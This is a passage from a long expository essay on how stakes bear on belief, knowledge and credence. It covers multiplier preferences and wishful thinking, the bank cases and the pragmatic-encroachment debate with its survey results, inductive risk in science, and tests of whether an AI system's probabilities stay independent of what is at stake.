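QuantEcon's lecture notes *Risk and Model Uncertainty* give a good reason to prefer the second description: Q depends on the plan under evaluation. For a plan that yields +10 in the disaster and 0 otherwise, the tilt reverses and the effective probability falls to about 0.14%. If Q were a belief, an agent comparing this plan with the first would have to believe that the same disaster has a probability of both 6.9% and 0.14%. P is the same for both plans, so people and programs can carry it from one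 decision to another, as they need to do with a belief.

*Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) also treats the pessimism as a tool. Its imaginary consumer uses Bayes' rule to update on two models of growth in US consumption that fit data from 1948 to 2009 about equally well. The consumer then gives extra weight to whichever model implies lower utility, and may act as if nearly certain of the one in which changes in growth last a long time, while knowing that the data cannot settle which model is right. Hansen and Sargent describe this as acting "as if" a malevolent alter ego had twisted the probabilities.

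An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg can distinguish such an agent from someone merely averse to risk. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Suppose winning has a utility of 10, losing has a utility of 0, and k = 5. If the agent also estimates the chance of winning with the unknown urn at one half, she values a bet on the known urn at 5 and a bet on the unknown one at about 2.83. Ordinary risk aversion would affect both bets equally. She also doesn't think red is unlikely, because she is just as reluctant to bet on black. Her choices still fit either pessimism about the unknown urn or a stronger dislike of uncertainty when the chances are unknown, since Strzalecki proves that multiplier preferences have both representations.

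### Wishful thinking and optimistic planning

Reversing the sign of the tilt gives a belief proportional to P × exp(u/k), which raises the probability assigned to good outcomes. With k = 5, a 1% chance of a prize worth 10 becomes 6.9%, and a 1% chance of a disaster worth −10 becomes about 0.14%.

*Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy 2019) derives wishful beliefs from the pleasure of anticipation. The agent chooses beliefs to maximise the utility she expects, minus a penalty that grows with the relative entropy between her beliefs and those of an objective observer. The penalty reflects how easily experience would contradict her. She therefore distorts her beliefs most when outcomes are uncertain and the payoffs differ greatly, and she cannot come to believe that an impossible event is possible. In *Priors and Desires* (Mayraz 2011), payoffs affect beliefs as if they were evidence, and a single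 parameter represents both optimism (positive values) and pessimism (negative values).

The mathematics closely resembles that of multiplier preferences, but Caplin and Leahy mean that people really hold the distorted beliefs. They cite a study in which racetrack bettors who had placed a bet rated their horse's chances more highly than bettors still waiting in line did.

A similar optimism can arise by accident in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn reward. Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains how to turn planning into a question about probabilities. The programmer adds an imaginary observation that the system acted optimally, with probability proportional to exp(reward), and infers which actions probably led to it. If chance affects the results of actions, conditioning on this observation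 changes the system's beliefs about its luck as well as its actions, so it expects better luck than it should.

Consider a gamble with a 1% chance of a reward of 5 and otherwise nothing. Given the imaginary observation, the probability of winning is

0.01 × exp(5) / (0.01 × exp(5) + 0.99) ≈ 0.60.

The method values the gamble at the logarithm of the denominator, about 0.91, so it would choose the gamble over a certain reward of 0.5, even though the gamble earns only 0.05 on average. Levine's remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let the inference change only the choice of actions. The system then chooses actions using the real odds, rather than odds inferred by assuming that things went well.

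### Evidence beyond a single choice

An agent's choices in one task are not the only evidence about her. The two descriptions of the walker predict the same choices, but if it rains on 20% of the days with a given forecast, a credence of 0.2 is well calibrated and one of 0.5 is not. Since she might be badly calibrated, this frequency is evidence about her belief only if there is reason to think that she forecasts well.

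Asking her for a probability and scoring it for accuracy is more direct. Under a common rule, someone who reports a chance of rain r loses (1 − r)² points if it rains and r² if it doesn't, and her expected loss is lowest when r is her credence. But the score must matter equally in both kinds of weather. If she has a credence of 0.5 and cares 0.4 times as much about points in rain and 1.6 times as much when it is dry, her best report is

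(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.2.

A scored report is also a choice, so the original ambiguity returns. The problem is less serious for a predictor trained only on this score, since its designers set the penalties and can weight rain and dry weather equally. With people, experimenters can look for distortions that the payments do not explain. In an experiment by Mayraz, people predicted an asset's price from a chart. They received a bonus for accuracy and a separate award that rose with the price for one group and fell with it for the other. Those who gained from high prices had a reason to hedge by predicting low ones, since the bonus would then come when the award was small. They still made significantly higher predictions than the other group. The bias was smaller for charts that left less uncertainty, but paying more for accuracy did not reduce it. Because the bias ran against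 the incentive to hedge, it is better evidence of a change in belief than a cautious or reckless choice would be.

Several tasks that depend on the same fact also narrow the possibilities. The tilted beliefs of 6.9% and 0.14% each fit one plan, but only the untilted 1% fits both. Smolin and Wilder used this kind of evidence when they looked for a single number per patient that could explain a model's responses. A scaling of 0.4 in rain and 1.6 in dry weather could still fit any number of tasks, but it becomes less plausible if the same factors have to apply to umbrellas, harvests and games of chess.

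Engineers can also inspect the inside of an AI system. If it stores credences and payoffs separately, as a program built on a belief network does, they can test directly whether the credences are insulated from the payoffs. They can also change a credence by hand and see whether the system's decisions change accordingly. Some designs, such as the proposed Scientist AI, would make this easier by keeping prediction separate from goals. A theory that admits only choices as evidence excludes these tests, so the algebra shows a limit of such theories and does not prove that agents have no separate beliefs.

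### Systems with no separate parts

The objection has more force against a single network that reads a patient's records and a description of the possible harm, then recommends the medicine or abstains. Such a network may contain no number that represents the probability that the medicine is safe. Engineers could still test whether its choices fit a single credence, but they would first have to assume some utilities. Suppose they take the stated payoffs at face value, and the network abstains once the loss from an error exceeds 19 times the gain from a correct recommendation. That implies a credence of 0.95. If every payoff is multiplied by a thousand and the network now abstains above 6 times the gain, the implied credence is about 0.86. The network may have become more pessimistic about the medicine's safety, or it may be cautious in a way that the stated payoffs don't capture. Engineers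 could not tell which without further evidence.

Engineers can instead give the network a second output, the probability that the medicine is safe, and train that output only for accuracy. To test whether it is insulated from the stakes, they can keep the records fixed, change the description of the harm, and check whether the probability changes. The description must carry no information about safety. This test works whether or not the network has a belief in any deeper sense. The recommendation might still depend on other information in the network, so the engineers would also need to check that it follows the reported probability, or calculate the recommendation from that probability and their own utility table.

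## Whether knowledge depends on what is at stake

If a system reports the same probability after engineers change the description of the harm, that is evidence that its credence is insulated from the stakes. It doesn't settle whether the system, or a doctor who relies on it, knows that the medicine is safe. Philosophers who think stakes affect more than our choices mostly argue that they affect what we know, and often start from stories about ordinary errands.

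*Are Folks Purists or Pragmatic Encroachers?* (Wu 2023) quotes the best-known pair of cases, which the philosopher Keith DeRose published in 1992. In the first, a man and his wife are driving home on a Friday afternoon and plan to deposit their pay cheques, but the queues at the bank are long. It doesn't much matter when they deposit the cheques, so he suggests coming back on Saturday. She says that lots of banks close on Saturdays. He replies that he knows it will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and it was open until noon.

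In the other version, they have just written a very large and important cheque, which will bounce unless their pay reaches the account before Monday. His wife reminds him of this, adds that banks do change their hours, and asks whether he knows the bank will be open. He is as confident as before, but he answers that he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure.

Many philosophers find both answers correct, even though the man has the same evidence about the bank in both cases. Jason Stanley concluded that when nothing is urgent, the man knows the bank will be open, but when the large cheque might bounce, he doesn't know it.

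Pragmatic encroachers hold that such pairs are possible. Two people can both truly believe a claim, and match in everything that bears on whether it is true, while only one of them knows it because their practical situations differ. Purists deny this. For them, two people who match in belief, truth, evidence, reliability and the like must also match in what they know. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, makes the dividing line precise by counting a factor as truth-relevant if it raises or lowers the probability of the claim. An urgent cheque doesn't change the probability that the bank will open. The sister's sailing trip in Armendt's example may be a clue about the weather, so purists can agree that news of it affects what John knows. (Moral encroachers make a similar claim about moral stakes, which a later section covers.)

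### From action to knowledge

The man's second answer is weak evidence by itself, since he might just be speaking cautiously. Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, therefore argue from a general principle. Applied to the bank, their argument has four steps:

1. Knowledge does not require certainty. The man can know that the bank will open on Saturday even if there is some chance that it won't.
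2. If he knows it, his support for it is strong enough to justify acting on it.
3. When the cheque is urgent, his support is not strong enough to justify driving home.
4. So he does not know it then, although he does know it when nothing is urgent.

The decision threshold shows why the third step is plausible. Suppose the man's evidence supports a probability of 0.95 that the bank will open. Driving home gains him 1 if it opens, because he avoids the queue. If it stays shut, he loses 1 when the deposit can wait and 99 when it can't. The thresholds for driving home are therefore 0.50 and 0.99, so he should drive home in the first version and join the queue in the second. A purist can accept this, because it takes the second step to turn a difference in what he should do into a difference in what he knows.

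Fantl and McGrath call this step Clifford's Link, after William Clifford, a nineteenth-century writer who condemned a shipowner for stifling his doubts and sending an old ship full of emigrants to sea. They compare the shipowner with a visitor to a nautical museum who reads on a placard that an iron sailing ship is still seaworthy. The visitor can know this from reading the placard. A shipowner with no better evidence could not justifiably risk hundreds of lives on the ship, so by the link he would not know that it is seaworthy.

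The link between knowledge and stakes applies only to the situation a person is actually in. Someone who believes there is cumin in her kitchen usually doesn't need to check. If a relative with a deadly cumin allergy were about to visit, she would have to go home and look. Fantl and McGrath don't require her present evidence to be good enough for that imaginary visit, because almost any belief would fail such a test and nobody would know much.

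They defend the link by tracing what a piece of knowledge gives someone reason to believe and do. If the shipowner knows that the ship is seaworthy, he has a reason to believe that it would return from a modest voyage. It would be odd to deny that he also has a reason to believe that an inspection would waste money, and just as odd to deny that he has a reason to skip it. In their imagined dialogues, the shipowner's son sounds absurd when he grants each conclusion but keeps asking what reason his father has for the next.

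A critic could grant that the shipowner has a reason to sail but say that the danger outweighs it. The shipowner would then have to weigh the fact that the ship is seaworthy against the serious risk that it isn't. Fantl and McGrath find such weighing absurd even as a private thought, and conclude that a claim too risky to act on is not available as a reason at all. When people say things like "it is seaworthy, but I'd better not send it out, just in case", Fantl and McGrath think they are wavering between two views.

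John Hawthorne and Stanley defend a stronger principle. They hold that when a choice depends on a claim, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for that choice if and only if one knows it. They appeal partly to how people criticise and excuse behaviour, as in the complaint "You knew I forgot my key" and the excuse "I didn't know you were allergic to peanuts".

Baron Reed, who wrote the opposing essay in the same volume, replies that people also judge actions by many standards besides knowledge. A professor whose student didn't graduate with honours can defend his letter of recommendation by saying that he had every reason to believe she would. He didn't know it, since it was false, but he acted reasonably in writing the letter, which is a problem for Hawthorne and Stanley's principle. Clifford's Link is unaffected, because it is only the claim that knowledge is enough for action,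 not that action requires it.

### Does knowledge require certainty?

An infallibilist rejects the first step and says that knowledge leaves no chance of error. On that view, the man doesn't know in either version when the bank opens, so he has no knowledge to lose when the cheque is large. But people would then know very little about opening hours or medicines, a conclusion Fantl and McGrath prefer to avoid.

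Infallibilists can avoid this scepticism by saying that whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 for her, as on the view that a person's evidence is what she knows. But that view has trouble with the woman who could win a penny by risking her house on the library's closing time. According to Kim, Timothy Williamson concedes that knowledge and practical reasoning seem to be linked but denies that knowledge depends on the stakes. Williamson suggests that people in both low- and high-stakes cases may know the claim without knowing that they know it, and that we judge their reasoning more harshly for this when the stakes are high.

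Fallibilists, who accept the first step, have to say how probable a claim must be before someone can know it. A fixed number such as 0.95 looks arbitrary. Fantl and McGrath answer that the probability is high enough when the chance of error doesn't prevent someone from basing beliefs and actions on the claim. Encroachment would then help explain where the threshold lies, even for someone without strong intuitions about the bank cases. Kim notes that reliabilists, who explain knowledge by the reliability of the process that produced the belief, offer a fallibilist theory that leaves out practical factors. They too would need to say how reliable the process must be.

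Hawthorne explores encroachment as an answer to scepticism. The sceptic says that you can't rule out being a brain in a vat, and so can't know that you have hands. If the standard for knowledge depends on your practical situation, you might know in ordinary life that you have hands and that you aren't a brain in a vat, but know neither under a stricter standard. But Kim points out that talking about brains in vats doesn't change anyone's practical situation, so encroachment doesn't explain why such talk makes people doubt what they know.

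### Knowledge that is not good enough to act on

Several purists reject the link itself. In an example from Jessica Brown, a surgeon has studied a patient's chart and knows that she must remove the left kidney. It still seems reasonable for her to check the chart just before operating. An encroacher can answer either that the surgeon doesn't know until she has checked, or that she does know but surgeons ought to follow a rule of checking however much they know. The second answer would preserve the link, which requires only that, if she knows, weak support for the claim isn't what makes skipping the check wrong.

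The second answer doesn't help with Reed's example, in which a researcher asks him when Julius Caesar was born. He gets a jelly bean for a correct answer, a horrible electric shock for an incorrect one, and nothing if he stays silent. He remembers that it was 100 BC and tells himself that he knows it, but he isn't sure enough to risk the shock. His support for the date is too weak for the gamble, and no rule forbids him to answer, so the link implies that he doesn't know it. Fantl and McGrath grant that he might naturally say that he knows, but add that nobody would be surprised if he said he didn't.

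Reed then imagines playing two games at once. The second game uses the same question about Caesar, but a correct answer wins $1,000 and a wrong one earns a gentle slap on the wrist. It makes sense to stay silent in the first game and answer in the second. Hawthorne and Stanley's principle then implies that he both knows and doesn't know the date. They could say that he knows it relative to one game only, but then he couldn't safely combine pieces of knowledge that belong to different decisions. The same problem arises when credences differ between a routine form and a penicillin injection.

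Fantl and McGrath's one-way link avoids the contradiction. If the date isn't well enough supported for every action it suggests, the player doesn't know it. He may still answer for the $1,000, because the link doesn't require knowledge for action. But then he loses his knowledge because of the electric shock, even in a game where nobody threatens to shock him.

Reed also explains why it seems odd to weigh a fact against the risk that it is false. He thinks that when people begin to worry about that risk, they stop using the claim as a reason and use its probability instead. The shipowner stops reasoning from "the ship is seaworthy" and reasons from "the ship is probably seaworthy", though he may still know that it is seaworthy. Reed adds that someone who combines many known claims can't ignore the risk of error even when little is at stake. If twenty independent claims each have a probability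 of 0.95, the chance that all are true is about 0.36. Fantl and McGrath accept limits on such reasoning, which Reed takes to suggest that known claims were never safe to use in all reasoning.

Both sides therefore agree that the shipowner should stop treating the ship's seaworthiness as settled, but they disagree about whether he no longer knows that it is seaworthy. Reed's description is simpler for anyone who already assigns probabilities to their beliefs, because they had a probability for this one all along.

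### The word "know" and the state of mind

DeRose devised the bank cases to support contextualism, the view that the word "know" expresses different standards in different conversations. On this view, the man can speak truly in both versions because "I know" makes a weaker claim when little is at stake. Contextualists usually take the standard from the speaker's situation, while encroachers such as Stanley take it from the situation of the person whose knowledge is in question. The man is talking about himself, so he is both the speaker and that person, and the bank cases can't be used to decide between the two views.

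DeRose's later story about an office, which Kim retells, separates the speaker's stakes from those of the person she is talking about. Thelma, Louise and Lena see a colleague's hat on his door and overhear a remark that suggests he is at work. Thelma, who is settling a small bet, says that Lena knows he was there. Louise, whom the police are questioning about a crime, says that Lena doesn't know. Lena's evidence and practical situation are the same throughout. If Thelma and Louise are both right, Lena's stakes can't explain the difference, so anyone who thinks that knowledge depends on the knower's stakes must say that one of them is mistaken. Fantl and McGrath suggest that people may sometimes apply the standards of their own situation to others, since someone who needs information to act on may not care what is at stake for her informant.

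Jennifer Nagel offers purists a psychological explanation. People facing high stakes feel less need to reach a settled judgement, so they think harder and become less confident. If the man no longer firmly believes that the bank will be open, purists can agree that he doesn't know it, since knowledge requires belief. In DeRose's story, however, he is as confident as before. Nagel's account also doesn't explain why Louise denies that Lena knows, because Lena isn't under any pressure.

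Brown has also suggested that it would be improper for the man to say "I know" when the cheque is urgent, even if it were true, because his wife could take it to mean that they needn't check.

In *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Lloyd (2026) illustrates the standard purist answer with an example. A host makes peanut butter sandwiches and nut-free ones that look almost identical, and remembers that the nut-free ones are on the right in the fridge. Then he learns that a guest has a severe peanut allergy. An evidentialist, who thinks that what we should believe depends only on evidence, says that the host still knows which sandwiches are nut-free, but that learning of the allergy changes whether he should serve them.

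Reed adds that knowledge comes in degrees, because a person's justification can exceed the minimum for knowledge by different amounts. On this proposal, the host knows well enough to eat the sandwich himself but not well enough to give it to his guest. When someone says that the host "doesn't know", listeners take this to mean that he doesn't know well enough for the occasion.

Sarah Moss, who published *How to Do Without Encroachment* in *Mind* in 2024, argues in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* that partial beliefs can be knowledge in just the same way as full beliefs. This suggests another way for purists to connect knowledge with action. In both versions of the case, the man at the bank might know that there is a 95% chance it will open on Saturday. That knowledge would justify driving home when little is at stake and queueing when a lot is. An encroacher could still ask whether he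 also knows that the bank will open, which was the original question.

Pragmatic encroachment is the view that whether someone knows something can depend on what is at stake. Blake Roeber concluded in *The Pragmatic Encroachment Debate* (2018) that the arguments for it from cases and from principles both face insurmountable problems. In *How to Argue for Pragmatic Encroachment*, he nevertheless holds that the view is right, for reasons its defenders have overlooked.

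### Offers that destroy knowledge

If the link holds, a stranger can take away someone's knowledge by offering a bet. Suppose a passer-by offers to pay the man $10 if the bank opens on Saturday, and the man must pay $1,000 if it doesn't. If the bank will open, he gains $10 by accepting. But at a probability of 0.95, the bet is worth 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$40.50, so he should refuse. His support for the claim that the bank will open is too weak to justify acting on it, so by the link he no longer knows it. If the passer-by walks away, the man knows it again, although he has learned nothing about the bank.

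The bet needn't involve much money. Risking one dollar to win one cent has the same decision threshold, about 0.99, so it would have the same effect. *Knowledge* (Weatherson 2024), a book-length defence of the view that knowledge depends on practical interests, distinguishes high-stakes situations from those with long odds, where someone has much more to lose than to gain.

Reed collects sentences that would be true if encroachment were true. A gambler, for instance, could truly say that he would know the Bears had won if only he had bet less on them. Reed observes that nobody talks like this. Hawthorne, and Fantl and McGrath, reply that other facts about knowledge sound just as strange. Many philosophers think that someone looking at the one real barn in a district full of fake ones doesn't know it is a barn. It follows that she would know if there weren't so many fakes around, which also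 sounds odd. Reed finds this less odd, and thinks sentences about stakes should be common in everyday deliberation if they are true.

He also describes how an investor could lose money if knowledge depended on the stakes. A reliable broker recommends a stock, so the investor knows that it will rise and puts a quarter of his assets into it. He does this twice more. When the broker offers to move the last quarter, she points out that he would then have everything in one stock. The stakes are now too high for him to know that it will rise, so he sells all of it. With nothing at stake, he knows again that it will rise and starts buying again, and he pays the broker a fee for every trade.

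This loop relies on Hawthorne and Stanley's principle, because the investor sells only if keeping a stock requires knowing that it will rise. Someone who accepts only the one-way link could avoid the fees by keeping the shares he has, because they will probably rise, and declining the last quarter, because it is too risky.

Eaton (2018), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, argues that a popular version of the view has another strange result, which is that a person can gain knowledge of a claim by getting evidence against it, if that evidence also lowers the stakes. For example, the man with the urgent cheque might receive a letter from his bank saying that it is reviewing its Saturday hours and will honour any cheque written this week. The probability that the bank opens tomorrow might fall from 0.95 to 0.93, but the decision threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.50. He can now reasonably drive home, so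 on this view he can know that the bank will open, even though his evidence is worse than before.

Fantl and McGrath admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive. They say that anyone who can't accept it could deny that knowing a claim always makes it available as a reason for belief. The rest of their argument doesn't mention knowledge and would still show that stakes affect which claims a person has as reasons. So a purist who keeps knowledge independent of stakes in this way still has to let practical matters into epistemology.

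### How people judge the cases

Stanley and DeRose both appealed to what competent speakers would say, and in about 2010 experimenters began asking speakers directly. Wesley Buckwalter, Adam Feltz and Chris Zarpentine, and Joshua May and colleagues gave people stories in which the evidence stayed the same but the stakes varied. They found little sign that the stakes affected whether readers thought the character knew.

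Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, suspected that some readers in earlier studies had missed the difference in stakes, and noted that those studies had recruited only in the United States. They gave one version of the bank story to each of 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries, in 14 languages. They analysed only the answers of the 3,530 who could say afterwards whether the deposit was important. Of these, 85% judged that the man's claim to know was true when little was at stake, and 82% when a lot was. The effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.051, and researchers usually count 0.1 as small. The effect was statistically significant only in Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan, and was small in each.

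Some readers might have been taking the man's point of view instead of giving their own, so Rose and colleagues also asked whether he knows or only thinks he knows. Far fewer people said he knows, but the gap between the stories was still small, at 63% against 58%.

Ángel Pinillos instead asked participants how many times Peter, a student, would have to proofread his English paper before he knew that it had no typos. The median answer was 2 when typos hardly mattered and 5 when they mattered a lot. Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found that the effect remained when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". Participants were probably judging how careful Peter has to be, which makes the result weaker support for encroachment than it first appears.

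Chandra Sripada and Stanley wrote about Hannah, who is allergic to pine nuts and is eating at a restaurant that may have used them. According to the abstract in Man Without Qualities' *Symposium on Pragmatic Encroachment* (2012), they saw their results as strong support for Stanley's view. Rose and colleagues find the results less convincing, because ratings differed by less than one point on a seven-point scale between the two versions of the story, and readers seemed neutral in both about whether Hannah knew. Another team repeated the experiment and did not find the effect in the stories where Sripada and Stanley had found it, but did find it in one where they had not.

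The wording of the question seems to explain much of the disagreement. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* reports a study of 17 populations in 11 countries. Stakes made no difference when people judged whether a character with fixed evidence knew something, but they did when people said how much evidence the character would need to know it.

In experiments with Chinese participants, Wu asked about knowledge and action together. In the second, 272 people each read one story about a bank, a flight or a piece of coursework, and chose one of four descriptions of the character.

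| Description chosen | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows, and needs to check | 26.6% | 54.2% |
| Knows, and doesn't need to check | 46.1% | 24.3% |
| Doesn't know, and needs to check | 21.1% | 18.8% |
| Doesn't know, and doesn't need to check | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Higher stakes moved people from the second row to the first. If they thought like encroachers, they should have moved to the third. The share who thought the character needed to check rose from about 48% to 73%, while the share who thought he knew rose slightly, from about 73% to 79%. A purist would predict this pattern, in which the stakes affect the decision but not the judgement about knowledge. An earlier experiment with another 272 people had given similar results, but its wording allowed people to think the character needed to check something else, such as the exact opening hours.

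Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou found a much larger effect when they asked people whether they would take back a claim. Participants imagined saying "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and then learning something new. *The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov 2025) reports that 9.8% took the claim back when the new information was irrelevant, 48% when it raised the stakes, and 96.1% when it was evidence that the bank would be closed. In a version about typos, the figures were 5.9%, 24% and 58%.

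Shurakov repeated the bank experiment with 600 people from the United States and the United Kingdom, and again found that more people took the claim back when the stakes rose. The same happened when the claim was that a colleague, Peter, knew the opening hours. This result doesn't fit encroachment well, because the news raised the stakes for the speaker but not for Peter. Shurakov thinks it favours contextualism or a related view. The effect persisted in a further experiment, in which participants first said whether they agreed with the knowledge claim.

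A speaker can take back "I know" without thinking it was false. If she learns that a large cheque may bounce, she might no longer want anyone to rely on her word, much as Brown suggests. So the retraction studies show that stakes affect what people are willing to say, but answers to the direct questions give little support to the idea that ordinary people think knowledge itself depends on the stakes. Fantl and McGrath's argument could still be sound, since it depends on whether the link holds, not on how most people use the word "know".

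### What happens to the probability

Someone who thinks knowledge depends on the stakes can accept the whole case for insulated credences. In the bank example, the evidence supported a probability of 0.95 in both versions, and the urgent cheque raised only the probability the man needed in order to know.

A purist and an encroacher would likewise both tell the hospital system to withhold the medicine if its credence that the medicine is safe is 0.95 and an error would mean a loss of 99. The purist may add that the system knows the medicine is safe, and the encroacher that it doesn't, but neither has a reason to change the 0.95. The encroacher might also hold that full belief depends on the stakes, perhaps because full belief exists to simplify reasoning, and still keep the credence at 0.95.

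Stakes could still affect a person's credence in two ways. First, if her evidence is everything she knows, then losing knowledge when the stakes rise also means losing evidence, and the probability falls with it. Second, if Nagel is right about how people think under pressure, their confidence may really drop when the stakes rise, though this psychological effect wouldn't show that it ought to.

For an encroacher, "known" is a poor label to pass from one decision to another. If the system marks "not allergic to penicillin" as known while filling in a routine form, a second program that approves injections needs the probability, 0.95, rather than the label, because the claim may not count as known when a life depends on it.

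## Classifications, error costs and moral stakes

A label such as "known" or "safe" doesn't show how much evidence was required to apply it. In his 1953 paper "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments", the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't decide how much evidence is enough without relying on their values. He started from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is partly an ethical question.

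In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) illustrates the argument with two factory inspections. Sample tests might show that a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate ball bearings are equally likely to be sound. An inspector could still reasonably accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a bad vaccine would do far more harm. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

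### Reporting a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey agreed that acceptance depends on values, but he concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. People may rely on the claim that a batch of vaccine is free of live virus for different purposes. A physician may want to give the vaccine to children and a vet to pet monkeys, and the same evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. Accepting or rejecting the claim for everyone would then be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would be too strict for every less dangerous use. Jeffrey therefore proposed that the scientist give the physician and the vet the same probability that the claim is true and let each decide what to do.

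He admitted that this bears little resemblance to science as we know it. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without adding a probability. This view also requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable.

Rudner had already answered this proposal in 1953. He wrote that to report that a hypothesis has probability p, a scientist must accept another hypothesis, that its probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. This seems right about credences, since someone can be 95% confident of rain without first accepting a claim about her own confidence. It's less convincing about published figures, because someone has to decide when a figure is good enough to publish. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele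 defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, and uses the difference between private and public decisions to complete Rudner's second argument.

The hospital system can output 0.95 without accepting anything, but its developers must at some point accept that its probabilities are accurate enough for doctors to use. They should test it more thoroughly than a program that recommends films. The stakes affect how much testing the developers do, and perhaps whether they release the system, but are no reason to change the 0.95.

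### Values in data and methods

Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that values enter before anyone calculates a probability, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. If so, reporting the probability won't keep values out. Policymakers never see most of the choices scientists make, so they can't weigh the risks for themselves. Scientists also have public authority, and Douglas thinks they have the same responsibility as everyone else for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes.

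Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years, and pathologists then examined slides of their livers for tumours. A pathologist reviewed the female rats' slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists reviewed them again in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three evaluations gave different tumour counts for the same slides. The seven disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote.

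A pathologist who calls every borderline growth in rat livers cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to needlessly costly regulation, while calling them all harmless may leave the public exposed. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally help, since a lenient or strict pathologist would treat both groups alike. But the livers of the rats on higher doses showed other signs of poisoning, so the pathologists could tell which ones they were. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which error would be worse.

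She finds the same problem in the choice of a significance level, since a stricter level means fewer false alarms but more missed effects. Larger studies reduce both errors, but a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Scientists face the problem again when they decide whether dioxin is harmless below some dose. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

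Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, as when an experimenter refuses to use people without their consent, from an indirect role, in which values help decide how to handle the risk of error. She doesn't think scientists may believe whatever would be convenient, because wanting a claim to be true is no evidence for it.

Some of the choices she describes could be left to someone else. Suppose that, of 50 rats, 10 have clear tumours and 8 each have a growth with a 50% chance of being cancerous. A cautious pathologist reports 18 tumours and a lenient one 10. A third could report 10 clear cases and 8 at 50%, for an expected total of 14, and let regulators decide how to treat the doubtful ones. Recording the seven pathologists' votes instead of only the majority verdict would also preserve information. But nobody can report every uncertainty, and a laboratory can't run every possible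 study. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend the argument from inductive risk on the grounds that enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

AI systems can inherit such choices from their training data. Suppose that among 100 similar scans, 10 clearly show cancer and 20 are borderline, and that 5 of the borderline patients turn out to have cancer. If radiologists label every borderline scan "cancer" to be safe, a system that learns from their labels will report a 30% chance of cancer for scans like these, although the true rate is 15%. The system may pass a test for insulation because its output stays the same whatever a doctor says is at stake, but the 30% figure already reflects the radiologists' view of the stakes.

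A system that outputs only a diagnosis does not show how it weighed the possible errors. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four language models, including two versions of GPT-5, for the probability of a disease and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They worked out which relative weights on missed cases, false alarms and deferrals best explained the decisions. All the models had trouble describing the weights their decisions implied. A doctor who asked such a model how it weighed missed cases against false alarms could therefore get a misleading answer, which is a further reason to ask for the probability and weigh the errors openly.

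### When a belief could wrong someone

The costs in Rudner's argument come from acting on a mistaken hypothesis. Moral encroachers hold that moral stakes can also affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. Many of their examples concern beliefs about a person based on statistics about a group. In one from Renée Bolinger, someone concludes that Jones is a janitor because most Salvadorans at the school are janitors.

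Bolinger argues that this inference can be an epistemic mistake as well as a moral one, because the person takes it for granted that Jones is a janitor when the evidence isn't good enough given the costs of being wrong. Members of the group also face such mistakes disproportionately often. Rima Basu likewise holds that a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher. With Mark Schroeder, she has argued that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, even if the believer never acts on it or tells anyone. Sarah Moss extends moral encroachment to credences, so even the opinion that Jones is probably a janitor could be epistemically flawed for partly moral reasons.

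Georgi Gardiner criticises moral encroachment in a 2018 essay, using the case of someone who believes a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant because most women there are. Gardiner thinks we can explain what is morally wrong with such beliefs without letting morality change the standard of evidence. Gardiner also thinks we can't judge these beliefs apart from the wider understanding they belong to. For example, someone might think of the statistic as soon as a woman enters the room but overlook her director's badge. An evidentialist can criticise that person for neglecting evidence, and anyone can criticise a habit of stereotyping colleagues.

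Suppose that 90% of the Salvadorans at the school are janitors and that nothing else about Jones is relevant. Bolinger's argument raises the standard for taking it for granted that he is a janitor, but can leave the credence at 0.9. Moss goes further and questions the credence itself. But even if a credence of 0.9 falls short of knowledge for moral reasons, it doesn't follow that 0.6 would be better. Someone who used 0.6 for everyone in Jones's position would be badly calibrated.

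If a belief can wrong someone even when it is accurate and stays private, raising the threshold for action won't prevent the wrong. The believer might do better to form no opinion, and a developer can likewise decline to build a system that estimates certain things about people. That would be a moral decision about which questions the system addresses, made without distorting its answers to them.

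### Risk scores and diagnoses

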